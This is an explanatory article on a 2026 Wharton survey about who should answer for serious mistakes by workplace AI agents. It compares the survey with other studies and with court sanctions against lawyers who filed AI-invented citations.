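# The 2026 Wharton survey on who is responsible for AI mistakes at work

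## The survey and its question about AI mistakes

In October 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published their fourth annual survey of how large American companies use artificial intelligence. The researchers asked who should be held responsible when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, makes a serious error at work. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter of respondents named the employee using the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team, the central staff who set and check its rules on risk, compliance and AI use. Around 10% named the AI vendor, and about as many were unsure.

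These rounded figures come from press accounts and add up to about 95%. Either the three large groups are each slightly above a quarter, or a few respondents gave some other answer. The rounding is too coarse to tell which of the three groups was largest.

### Agents, accountability, blame and liability

Most people know AI as a chatbot, where a person types a question, reads the reply and decides what to do next. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* contrasts this with an agent, which completes the entire task. To do that, an agent needs connected tools, such as an email account it can send from, a customer database it can change or a web shop whose prices it can set. Unless someone has to approve its steps first, an agent's mistake may reach a customer before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer goes no further until a person acts on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's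 *Agentic AI at Scale* acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and some people reserve the term for systems that pursue goals, make decisions and adapt without constant human oversight.

Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, told Bloomberg about an employee of a major American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. The instructions contained a mistake, and the agent followed them, sending false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Thousands of service requests followed. Entrepreneur, which retells the case, does not name the retailer, and Walter's company has a commercial interest in such stories, but this one does not depend on an unusual technical failure.

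In everyday speech, the word "responsible" would cover several different questions about that case. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences inside an organisation. Someone has to tell the retailer's executives how the messages went out, and someone has to pay for the service calls out of their budget. Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault for an error. Colleagues might well blame the employee who wrote the instruction, even if company rules make the manager accountable for every message to customers. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished for harm. A customer who lost money over a false cancellation would normally turn to the retailer, and would have little reason to care which employee wrote what.

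Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* gives a public-sector example of the legal question. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for people starting and running businesses. It wrongly told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, an answer nobody at City Hall had written. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose treating such systems roughly as medieval English law treated dogs. When a low-risk system has a clear owner, the owner stays legally responsible for fixing its mistakes and compensating anyone harmed. Under their proposal, the city is responsible for MyCity as its deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

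The user (the employee who instructs the agent or puts it to work), the manager and the risk team all work for the deployer, where they can be held accountable and blamed. The vendor is outside the deployer, which would need a contract or a law to make the vendor bear the consequences.

Press accounts of the survey do not list the AI agent itself among the answers. Management experts disagree on a related question. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches, and 69% did. A quarter objected that this treats AI as a special case and could distract from holding people and organisations accountable. The Wharton list of answers fits the objectors' view better. An agent has no job to lose and no budget to pay from, so the candidates are people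 and companies.

### The study and its authors

The survey report is titled *The Adaptive Advantage: Who's Winning With AI and How*, and Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) dates it to 13 October 2026. Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna (Sonny) Tambe led the work. Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, and Tambe, a professor of operations, information and decisions there, direct Wharton Human-AI Research, the research centre behind the study. Korst founded Mindspan Labs, an AI consultancy, and Wharton Human-AI Research's *As AI Takes On More Work, Which Skills Matter Most?* also lists him as a partner at GBK Collective.

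According to *Accountable Acceleration*, the report on the third wave (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), GBK led the first study in 2023 with Puntoni, and the joint study with Wharton began in 2024. By 2025 Wharton Human-AI Research was the sponsor and GBK did the research and analysis. GBK is a consultancy for marketing strategy and market research, but Korst's other company, Mindspan Labs, is an AI consultancy, so one of the three study leaders has a commercial interest in the subject. That interest matters more for the survey's findings on financial returns than for the question about AI mistakes, where no answer favours anyone's product, though companies that find they don't know who is accountable may well look for a consultant.

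The published method of the 2025 wave is the best guide to how the series works. About 800 people completed an online questionnaire of about 15 minutes between 26 June and 11 July 2025. All were senior decision makers at commercial companies in the United States with at least 1,000 employees and more than $50 million in revenue. They worked in functions ranging from legal and IT to marketing and purchasing. The 2024 wave was about the same size, and the 2023 wave had around 670 respondents. Korst and Puntoni call the design a repeated cross-section, which means that each wave uses a new sample instead of following the same people. Changes from one year to the next may therefore reflect differences in who responded as well as changes in opinion.

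The survey grew in 2026 to cover 1,416 people in the United States, according to the study's press release, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026). For the first time, it included entry- and mid-level employees as well as leaders, a term the researchers use for managers, directors, vice presidents and top executives.

The study is mainly about whether companies' AI investments bring returns, and mistakes are a side issue. 80% of leaders reported positive returns, and 28% strongly positive ones. None of the eight key findings at the start of the press release concerns errors. The authors do, however, think clear ownership contributes to success. In a webinar on the results, they said that the organisations with the strongest returns redesign workflows, establish clear ownership and align employees around how to use AI, according to a summary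 by Wharton Human-AI Research. The three-way split over who is responsible for a serious mistake suggests that such ownership is often missing.

The survey collects opinions. In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, Puntoni said the 2025 wave gives "a very good sense for the vibe", meaning how people feel about the technology. Likewise, a respondent who names the risk team is expressing a view, which may not match any rule at the respondent's company.

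### Who answered, and what the question was

Press accounts conflict on who answered the question about mistakes. Entrepreneur describes more than 1,000 business leaders, including managers, directors, executives, owners and founders. Báo Hà Tĩnh, a Vietnamese news outlet that credits Bloomberg for the percentages, writes that leaders, managers and employees disagree. Both descriptions fit a total of 1,416 respondents. If more than 1,000 were leaders, the sample could include at most about 400 employees below them. The researchers may have asked everyone the question or only the leaders.

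The leaders-only version seems more likely. Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem* reports several other results from the same study, such as expected spending and the use of hours saved as a measure of success, for "managers and senior leaders" only. Báo Hà Tĩnh itself attributes the study's figures on AI autonomy to managers. The researchers evidently reported many results for leaders alone, and a journalist who knew that the sample also included employees could easily have attributed this one to the whole sample by mistake. This is an inference from how other results were reported, however, and the question about mistakes could be an exception.

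Respondents' rank would matter, because answers elsewhere in the survey vary with it. In 2026, 78% of leaders believed that employees receive adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. Similarly, 73% of leaders and 58% of those employees said AI had significantly changed workflows. Leaders also differed among themselves. In 2025, Korst and Puntoni found that 81% of those at vice-president level or above saw positive returns, against 69% of middle managers. People have a far more direct personal interest in who should answer for an error than in whether there are returns.

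Suppose that employees made up 400 of the 1,416 respondents, or 28%, and that the share of them naming the manager differed from the share of leaders doing so by 22 percentage points, the same gap as on training. The share for the whole sample would then differ from the share among leaders by about six points. If the reported share were 25%, the share among leaders could be 19% or 31%. That difference is enough to break the tie between the three main answers, but far too small to give any of them a majority.

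The question's exact wording is also uncertain, because neither account prints it. Entrepreneur variously refers to an agent, a bot, a tool and an AI system. Báo Hà Tĩnh begins with AI agents that cause serious consequences, but its paraphrase of the question refers to a "chatbot" making a significant error. If the researchers asked about chatbots, the result would mean something different, because a chatbot leaves the next step to a person, who is then the obvious one to hold responsible. But the article is more likely using the word loosely, since it also applies "chatbot" to the retailer's system, which sent emails to thousands of customers by itself and was an agent by any reasonable definition.

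A smaller discrepancy is that the first answer in English refers to the employee *using* the agent, while the Vietnamese phrase is closer to the employee who *deploys* it. At the retailer, one person did both. In a company where the IT department builds an agent and the sales staff give it daily instructions, these would be different people, and a respondent thinking of only one of them would answer with that person in mind.

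The verb also varies between reports. Entrepreneur moves between who is responsible, who should answer for the mistake and whom the respondents "blamed", while Báo Hà Tĩnh has the equivalent of who *should bear* responsibility. Most of these phrases point towards accountability in the sense defined above, since the respondents were saying who ought to answer for a mistake and had no particular error to blame on anyone. But a lawyer among them could have read "responsible" as "liable", and someone who had just been through a bad incident could have read it as "to blame". The question also described the error as "consequential", which respondents could have taken to mean anything from an embarrassing email to a large financial loss.

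### How much freedom companies give their AI

The survey also covers how far companies let AI act before a person steps in, which bears on who could have stopped a mistake. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports the answers of the managers in the study:

| What the company lets AI do | Share of managers |
|---|---|
| Carry out work, after a person has approved it | 48% |
| Offer suggestions or drafts, while a person makes the final decision | 35% |
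| Act on its own, with monitoring or spot checks | 17% |

The press release gives the same 17% and adds that 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows. The two groups in which AI does more than draft, 48% and 17%, add up to 65%, close to the 67%, although the researchers may have asked separate questions for the two results. If two thirds use agents and only about one in six lets them act autonomously, most of the agents in this survey must work under some form of human approval. The stricter definition of "agent", which covers only systems that run without constant oversight, would exclude many of them.

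In Walter's other case, a marketing employee at an American consumer electronics company used AI to set and post product prices. Because of a mistake in the prompt, one of the company's flagship devices was on sale at an 85% discount for three hours. More than 700 customers placed orders, and the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the result. If the AI had only drafted the price list, the wrong price would not have taken effect until a person acted on it. An approval step would have given someone a chance to notice the error before it went live, provided they read carefully.

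At nearly half of these companies, then, a serious mistake by an agent would normally be one that a person had reviewed and approved. The five answers don't list this person separately. The approver may be the user, the manager, or someone in another department who sees forty such requests a day. Respondents who pictured different approvers could have given different answers even if they all agreed that whoever signs off should be responsible for the outcome. At the 17% of companies where nobody approves individual actions, the people who might be held accountable are those who wrote the agent's instructions, chose its limits or were supposed to monitor it.

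Many companies seem not to have got that far. Korst told Bloomberg, according to a Vietnamese report in Báo Hà Tĩnh, that organisations are learning as they deploy the technology. He said that when he asked senior leaders about accountability, they most often replied that they had never thought about it. Yet only about a tenth of the survey's respondents were unsure. Both could be true if people who have never considered a question still choose an answer on a questionnaire, in which case part of the split consists of first reactions. Korst is unusually well placed to make this observation, but it is an impression from conversations rather than a count, and this account of it relies on a second outlet's translation.

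ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that in the 2025 survey, a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. Korst and Puntoni put the share with a Chief AI Officer at 60%, so the remaining few per cent had presumably given the job to somebody with another title. The 2025 figure is about whether anyone in the company is responsible for AI as a whole, while the 2026 split is about who is responsible for one bad action by one agent. A company can have a Chief AI Officer, a post that the 2026 study associates with stronger returns, and still have no rule for who is responsible when an agent sends 18,000 customers a false cancellation notice.

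## How to read the split, and what other surveys found

The shares for all five answers determine how often two randomly chosen respondents would agree. If the user, the manager and the risk team each get 25%, and the vendor and "unsure" each get 10%, the chance that both respondents name the user is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The chance is the same for the manager and for the risk team, and it is 1% each for the vendor and "unsure". The total is 3 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.10² ≈ 0.21, so two respondents would give the same answer about one time in five.

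That is close to the minimum of 20%, the chance that two respondents would agree if all five answers were equally popular. The rounded shares are missing five percentage points, but even if those all belong to the three leading answers, the chance of agreement rises only to 23%.

About three quarters of respondents placed responsibility inside the company that uses the agent, and only a tenth placed it with the vendor. Most respondents with an opinion agree that the company's own people should answer for the mistake, but disagree about which of them.

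### How precise the shares are

A survey of 1,000 people gives only an estimate of what everyone in similar jobs thinks. If the researchers drew those 1,000 at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of respondents. For a share of 25%, the margin is about ±2.7 percentage points. That means if the researchers repeated the survey many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the results would be within 2.7 points of the true share. If all 1,416 people in the study answered the question, the margin is ±2.3 points.

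Ranking two answers requires a wider margin, because one share can be too high by chance while the other is too low. For two answers with 25% each, the margin on the gap between them is 1.96 × √(0.50/1,000), or about 4.4 points. Suppose the unrounded results were 27% for the manager and 24% for the user. That three-point gap could easily arise by chance, so it wouldn't justify a headline saying the manager was the most common answer. But the vendor trails each of the leading answers by about 15 points, which is far too much for chance to explain.

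All of this assumes random sampling, which is hard to do with business people. Nobody has a complete list of the managers at large American companies, so research firms often use a survey panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. If the Wharton sample came from a panel, the margin of error covers only chance variation in which panel members answered, not any difference between people who join panels and people who don't.

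Suppose keen AI users make up 70% of the panel but only 40% of all managers, and 30% of keen users name the risk team, compared with 15% of other managers. The survey would then show 25.5% of managers naming the risk team, when the true share is 21%. That error is larger than the survey's margin of error, and a bigger sample from the same panel would have the same problem. Researchers can reduce it by giving more weight to groups that the panel underrepresents, but only if they know which groups those are.

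### Different rules, or no rules

Even a perfect random sample wouldn't answer the most important question, which is whether companies disagree with one another or people within each company are confused. The Wharton split could appear even if nearly every company had a clear rule about mistakes by agents and all its employees knew it. If 1,000 respondents each worked for a different company, a quarter of those companies might hold the user responsible, a quarter the manager, a quarter the risk team and a tenth the vendor, while another tenth had yet to decide. Respondents would then produce the split by reporting their own company's rule.

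The survey could produce the same result if no company had a rule and each respondent gave a personal opinion or a guess. At the retailer whose agent sent out false refund messages, a clear rule would have let someone know within minutes that explaining the error was their job, but without one, the employee, the manager and the risk team could each have said the job belonged to another while the service requests came in. The remedies differ as well. If a bank and a clothing chain both have clear rules, there may be nothing to fix, because they may have good reasons to choose different ones.

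The Wharton series surveys a new sample of individuals each year and was not designed to separate these situations. If each respondent comes from a different company, no one's answers can be compared with a colleague's, and adding more such respondents would not help.

Telling the difference would require a study with several respondents from each company. Researchers might recruit 100 companies and question ten people in each, including employees who use agents, their managers and members of the risk team. Everyone would read the same description of an incident and say who would be responsible for it at their company. If colleagues nearly always agreed but answers differed between companies, that would mean the companies had clear rules. If colleagues agreed only about 21% of the time, no more often than people from different companies do, that would mean the companies either had no rules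 or had rules their staff didn't know.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the same arithmetic can give a rough estimate. If a share c of companies have a rule that everyone knows, and people at the other companies answer as the whole Wharton sample did, two colleagues would agree with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.21. If the study found 60% agreement, about half the companies would have such a rule. This would be an upper estimate, because colleagues can also agree for other reasons, such as remembering the same bad incident. It would help if the researchers also asked each company for its written policy.

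### How the question could shift the answers

Some of the split may come from the form of the question. The shares add up to roughly 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one answer each. If they all thought the user, the manager and the risk team were equally responsible, they would have to pick one more or less at random, and the survey would show a three-way tie even though everyone agreed. Asking respondents to divide 100 points among the candidates would avoid this. If one person gave the user 40 points and the manager 35, and another did the reverse, the results would show that they nearly agreed, whereas a single-choice question would record only that they chose different answers.

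It also matters whether people were asked who "should" bear responsibility or who "would." Báo Hà Tĩnh words the Wharton question with "should," which invites an opinion about fairness. People asked who "would" bear it are making a prediction, and they may predict something they consider unfair.

A survey of IT executives suggests how far apart the two can be. In May 2026, the research firm Censuswide questioned 1,001 Americans at vice-president level or above, at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, for Workato, which sells a platform for controlling companies' AI. According to UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026), three in four believed that IT leadership would have to answer for an agent that broke internal policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Almost a quarter thought their company would expect them to resign or step aside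 after a serious public incident.

Many of these executives did not seem to think they were in control of the agents. Six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. They said a third of agents came directly from business units and employees, without IT oversight. If Censuswide had asked who *should* answer for those agents, some of the executives would surely have named the people who deployed them. Workato has an interest in IT executives being worried, and the respondents were predicting what would happen to their own group, so three in four may be too high a forecast.

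The Workato result also can't be compared directly with Wharton's split. UAI Notícias describes the share naming IT leadership, 75%, as more than double the share blaming the vendor. If the vendor's share was a little under half of 75%, the two add up to over 100%, so respondents must have been able to name more than one party. Nearly a quarter expected their company to blame the vendor in public after a serious incident, and more than a third expected it to try to settle the matter quietly, though a company could do either and still discipline an employee.

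The Wharton respondents also seem to have had no particular incident to judge, and the details of an incident can change the answer. At the retailer, an employee wrote a faulty instruction, which makes the user an obvious candidate. The answer might be different if the employee had asked for a day to test the agent and the manager had refused, if the risk team had supplied the instruction as an approved template, or if the instruction had been fine but a vendor update had changed how the agent interpreted it. Few people would name the same party in every version, and respondents who aren't given an incident have to imagine their own. Researchers could measure the effect by showing each respondent one version at random and comparing the results.

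### Other surveys about mistakes

The best-known earlier survey on the subject comes from Asana, which sells software for managing work. HR Dive dates the fieldwork to August 2025 and gives the sample as 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Asana wanted to know who was responsible when AI agents fail, and two sets of figures are in circulation:

| Who is responsible when an agent fails | Lower set | Higher set |
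|---|---|---|
| The end user | 20% | 22% |
| IT teams | 18% | 20% |
| The agent's creator | 9% | 9% |
| No one, or don't know | 39% | 33% |

Computing's *UK workers say AI agents are 'unreliable'* and Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* give the lower set of figures, and The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work* gives the higher set. The lower set very likely covers only the 1,021 British respondents. Both articles that give it have headlines about the UK, and their other figures also differ slightly from the overall results. For example, they put the share of workers who call agents unreliable at 64%, compared with 62% in the full sample.

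If that is right, subtraction gives the American answers, which are the better comparison with Wharton. About 24% of American workers named the end user, 22% named IT, 9% named the creator, and 27% said no one or didn't know, all to within a point or two because of rounding. The share naming the end user is almost the same as in the Wharton survey a year later.

The rest of the answers are harder to match. The press reports of Asana's results don't mention the manager or the risk team, and those of Wharton's don't mention the IT department. If Wharton had offered the IT department as an answer, some of the people who named the risk team might well have chosen it instead, since both are central departments that can restrict what an agent does. The creator in Asana's survey is also different from the vendor in Wharton's. The AI Economy describes the creator as the person who built the bot,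 who could be a colleague. The similar shares, 9% and about 10%, are probably a coincidence.

The surveys differ most in the share of people who named nobody. About 27% of the American workers Asana surveyed named nobody, while only about 10% of Wharton's respondents were unsure. Asana's figure combines people who didn't know with people who believed no one was responsible, an answer that reports of the Wharton survey don't list. Asana also did not filter by job title, whereas most or all of Wharton's respondents were leaders, who may be more willing to commit to an answer or may know more about their companies' rules.

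Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* also covers whether companies have rules at all. It separates "AI Scalers", which redesign their work around AI, from everyone else. Among the Scalers, 51% have a policy on AI use, compared with 23% of the rest. Fewer have clear agreements on which tasks belong to people and which to AI (33% and 13%). These agreements cover tasks rather than mistakes, but a company that hasn't settled who does the work is unlikely to have settled who answers for it. This is some evidence that missing rules explain the Wharton split. Computing advises some scepticism because Asana sells tools meant to fix such problems, and workers may also be unaware of policies that do exist.

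### Surveys about strategy and oversight

Other surveys that reporters cite as evidence of an accountability gap asked different questions. Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises on executive pay and leadership, asked 108 executives and board members in February and March 2026 who is accountable for AI strategy. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, reports that 32% of the corporate leaders named the C-suite (a company's most senior executives) as a group, 27% named individual business leaders, 22% named the level just below the C-suite, and 17% named heads of functions such as finance and legal.

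Among board members, by contrast, 90% said that leading AI effectively is the job of the C-suite and its direct reports. That answer covers at least two of the executives' four answers, which makes the difference look larger than it is. Combined, 54% of executives named either the C-suite or the level below it, still well below 90%.

The sample is also small. Even if all 108 people had answered as executives, the margin of error on a share of 32% would be about ±9 points, so the order of the four answers means little. The respondents came from 40 public companies, 58 private companies and 12 nonprofit or government bodies. That is 110 organisations for 108 people, so almost no directors can have been surveyed alongside an executive from their own company. Pearl Meyer found that directors and executives differ as groups, but it did not show that boards disagree with their own executives.

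Peter Thies, who co-wrote Pearl Meyer's report, told Gerut that executives care less about who owns AI because so many of them are involved with it, which is a reason not to worry much about the split. That is reasonable for strategy, since a finance chief and a head of sales can each run their own AI projects. It is less reassuring after a mistake, when a customer or regulator wants one explanation.

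The consulting firm PwC asked about AI oversight in a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (2026) places the fieldwork between May and July 2026. Only chief executives and security and risk leaders were asked who is accountable for AI governance and risk management. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* reports that 29% of them named the technology function or its chief, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the cybersecurity function or its chief. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يرفع مخاطر الأمن السيبراني... والشركات تختلف على من يتحمل المسؤولية* reports that 11% said responsibility was unclear because several functions shared it.

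Accounts of the wording conflict here too. Asharq Al-Awsat presents the answers as views on where responsibility *should* lie, while PwC writes about where it "sits", which describes current practice. PwC's own wording is the better guide. On that reading, its respondents were mostly describing how their own companies assign responsibility, and they split because companies assign it differently.

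Creating a dedicated AI role does not always settle who is accountable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, 33% of the same group said they had appointed someone to such a role, such as a chief AI officer. Since only 26% said that accountability sits with an AI leader or team, at least 7% must have created the role but left accountability elsewhere.

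An older survey by the research firm Gartner asked more than 1,800 executives who was primarily accountable for AI initiatives and their delivery. ITPro's *Businesses still don't know who's accountable for AI at executive level* reports that a quarter named the chief information officer, 16% an AI leader and 12% the head of a business unit. Another 12% were unsure or thought the question didn't apply. The technology chief was the most common answer in both the Gartner and PwC results, but with a small share each time.

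### What the surveys have in common

The calculation for the Wharton survey also works for three of the other surveys. Where the reported answers don't add up to 100%, the table gives a range. One end assumes the remaining respondents gave many different answers, and the other assumes they all gave the same one.

| Survey | What it asked about | Largest share | Chance that two respondents agree | Figures from |
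|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton and GBK, 2026 | A serious mistake by an agent | About 25%, for three answers | 21–23% | Entrepreneur |
| Asana, 2025 (both countries) | Failures by agents | 33%, no one or don't know | 21–23% | The AI Economy |
| PwC, 2026 | AI governance and risk management | 29%, technology function | 19–22% | PwC and Asharq Al-Awsat |
| Pearl Meyer, 2026 (executives) | AI strategy | 32%, the C-suite as a group | 25% | Gerut |

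The rates are similar partly because each survey offered a similar number of answers. If four answers were equally popular, two respondents would agree 25% of the time, and with five they would agree 20% of the time. But every survey's rate is close to the minimum for its own list of answers. Asana's rate also overstates agreement, because it counts two people who both said "no one" or "don't know" as agreeing. Only about one in ten Asana pairs would have named the same person or team.

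The lack of a majority answer appears across surveys with different sponsors, countries and wording, and in questions about mistakes, oversight and strategy. Large majorities appear only when everyone surveyed holds a similar position, as with Pearl Meyer's directors, who pointed to the executives, and Workato's IT executives, who expected to take the blame themselves. The answer seems to depend a lot on a person's job, which is another reason to find out exactly who answered the Wharton question.

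The surveys are less consistent on whether companies have rules. Among PwC's senior respondents, 72% named one of three functions as accountable for AI risk, and 11% said accountability was unclear. A third of the workers Asana surveyed said that no one was responsible for an agent's failures or that they didn't know who was. Both results could be true if companies have made arrangements that executives know about and employees don't. An earlier Asana survey provides some support for this. It asked employees and IT leaders the same question, and 37% of employees saw no clear owner of AI strategy, compared with 13% of IT leaders, according to Intelligent CIO North America. That question was about strategy, however, and an employee who doesn't know who owns AI strategy may still know who would be held responsible for a wrong price.

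## The case for holding the employee who used the agent responsible

About a quarter of the Wharton respondents said the employee using the agent was responsible. One argument for their answer is that the user had the best chance of preventing the error, because the user decided to give the task to an agent, wrote its instructions and knew the business well enough to recognise a wrong result. Using a tool also doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to do the job properly, and users who escape the consequences of one error have less reason to look for the next.

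Whether the user had the best chance of preventing an error depends on the incident. The claim about tools is a principle, and the claim about consequences is a prediction about how people behave.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, a Boston University professor who studies how AI affects workers, uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain the principle. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. Some companies now give their agents names and job titles, and Wiles worries that when something goes wrong, everyone there will say the agent made the mistake.

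### The false refund emails

The argument fits the case of a retailer whose agent sent false refund and cancellation emails to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, the employee had built the system. The employee probably also set it to send emails automatically instead of only drafting them, and so gave up the chance to catch the faulty instruction before customers saw the result.

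Walter, the vice president at the monitoring-software company Teramind, is the only source for the story, and outsiders can't check it because the retailer is unnamed. Neither Entrepreneur nor Báo Hà Tĩnh reports what the faulty instruction was, whether anyone tested the system, or who allowed it to email customers. Those details could shift much of the responsibility to someone else.

### Why consequences might make users check

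Suppose that checking an agent's instructions takes half an hour, which the company and the employee both value at $25. The check has a 1% chance of catching a mistake that would otherwise do $50,000 of damage. Skipping it saves $25 but adds $500 (1% × $50,000) to the expected damage, so the company wants the employee to check.

An employee who bears none of the damage just loses half an hour by checking. If the employee bears a share *s* of it, through a smaller bonus or a bad review, checking is worthwhile when *s* × $500 is more than $25, which means *s* is above 5%. Few employees could pay for $50,000 of damage, but in this example modest consequences are enough, as long as they reliably follow an error.

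Wiles describes a similar but non-financial motive. She told HCAMag that she would read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it because her name is at the bottom and she is clearly responsible for it. Experiments on how carefully people check AI work, including her own, test whether others behave this way.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers provide the best precedent, because courts have repeatedly had to decide who is responsible for their AI errors. Chatbots and AI research tools sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them in court filings. Under Rule 11 in American federal courts, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This duty to check is older than generative AI and applies whether a false citation came from a chatbot, a database or a textbook.

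In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a junior lawyer filed a fake citation after using Westlaw's AI research tool, CoCounsel, for the first time. She had asked a paralegal to check the citations and had not looked up the fake one herself. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the US District Court for the Northern District of California saw no need to establish whether the tool or a copying error had produced it, because she had filed it unchecked either way. He publicly admonished her and ordered four hours of training, but he counted her inexperience in her favour and did not fine her.

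In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a later order in the same lawsuit, Judge Kang of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did fine her supervisor $1,001 and barred his firm from paying it for him. The supervisor's name was on the brief, although he had not drafted, signed or read it. He had seen a disclaimer about the tool's accuracy, but said a sales representative had told him there was "no way" it could invent cases. Judges appear to rarely punish a lawyer mainly for failing to oversee a colleague, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026).

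In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026), New York judge Linda Kevins punished a junior lawyer, her supervisor and their firm after the junior lawyer filed a document that cited two non-existent cases. The junior lawyer denied using AI and said she had copied another lawyer's brief without verifying it. Kevins doubted this but considered the conduct punishable either way. The supervisor admitted that he didn't really know how to use AI, and Kevins concluded that he could not have properly supervised an associate's use of the firm's new AI research tool. The firm's handbook had rules on AI, but the firm still had to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

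Kevins attached a chart of penalties in other cases. Most entries about lawyers record a penalty for only one lawyer, but in some the court penalized others as well. The table below lists two of those cases, along with her own decision, a Kansas case covered by Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) and The Law Reporters' *AI-generated ‘Hallucinations’ in Patent Case* (2026), and a New York appeal covered by Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

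| Court | Lawyer who used AI or drafted the filing | Other lawyers | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York trial court (*Cassata*) | $1,000 | $1,000 for the supervisor | $8,000 |
| Kansas | $5,000 | $3,000 each for two, and apparently $1,000 for a fourth lawyer | None reported |
| Oklahoma | $3,000 | $2,000 for a lawyer who neither drafted nor signed, $1,000 for the managing partner | $23,423.90 between two firms |
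| Wyoming | $3,000 | $1,000 each for two | None reported |
| New York appeal court | $8,000 | None reported | $2,500 |

In every row, the lawyer who used AI or drafted the filing paid at least as much as any other individual. That supports giving the user the largest personal share of responsibility, but not all of it. In the Kansas case, only one lawyer had used AI, but the judge held the other signers responsible too, for failing to vet the filings.

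Most of the lawyers who paid alone had presumably both used the AI and signed the document, so we can't tell from their cases which of the two mattered. Cases in which one person used the AI and another signed are more informative. According to Kevins, law clerks who were not lawyers used AI for filings in Maryland and Utah, and the courts penalised the lawyers they worked for. A judge in New Mexico fined a lawyer $1,500 for signing a brief that he had paid an outside company to draft. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts an Oregon lawsuit over a family winery in which the court faulted the lawyers even though one of the clients may have helped to generate the 15 fake citations. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a New York lawyer whose offences included letting other people use his login to file documents that he had neither written nor reviewed.

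Courts evidently give more weight to who signed a document than to who typed the prompt. In a company, the nearest equivalent to the signer is whoever approves an agent's actions before it takes them. The legal precedent therefore applies directly to users who approve their own agent's actions, but if a manager has to approve them, it supports holding the manager responsible.

Someone who signs work done with AI can't leave the checking to another AI tool. In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge found he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. The judge later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client lost the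 case because of its lawyer's conduct, much as an employer may be liable to outsiders for an employee's mistake.

The comparison with lawyers is limited because a lawyer has a licence and a personal duty to the court, while the retailer's employee had no such professional duty. A brief also has no effect until someone files it, whereas the agent could send thousands of emails without anyone signing them. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes, but people still miss errors. ABA Journal describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which neither counsel nor the trial court noticed the invented cases.

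### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to blaming users comes from research on accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This shields the technology and the people who designed and managed it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

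One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off and the pilots had to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where they mainly monitored the computers. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

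American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

Elish finds the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever it was driving. Yet within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver, who had been looking down just before the crash.

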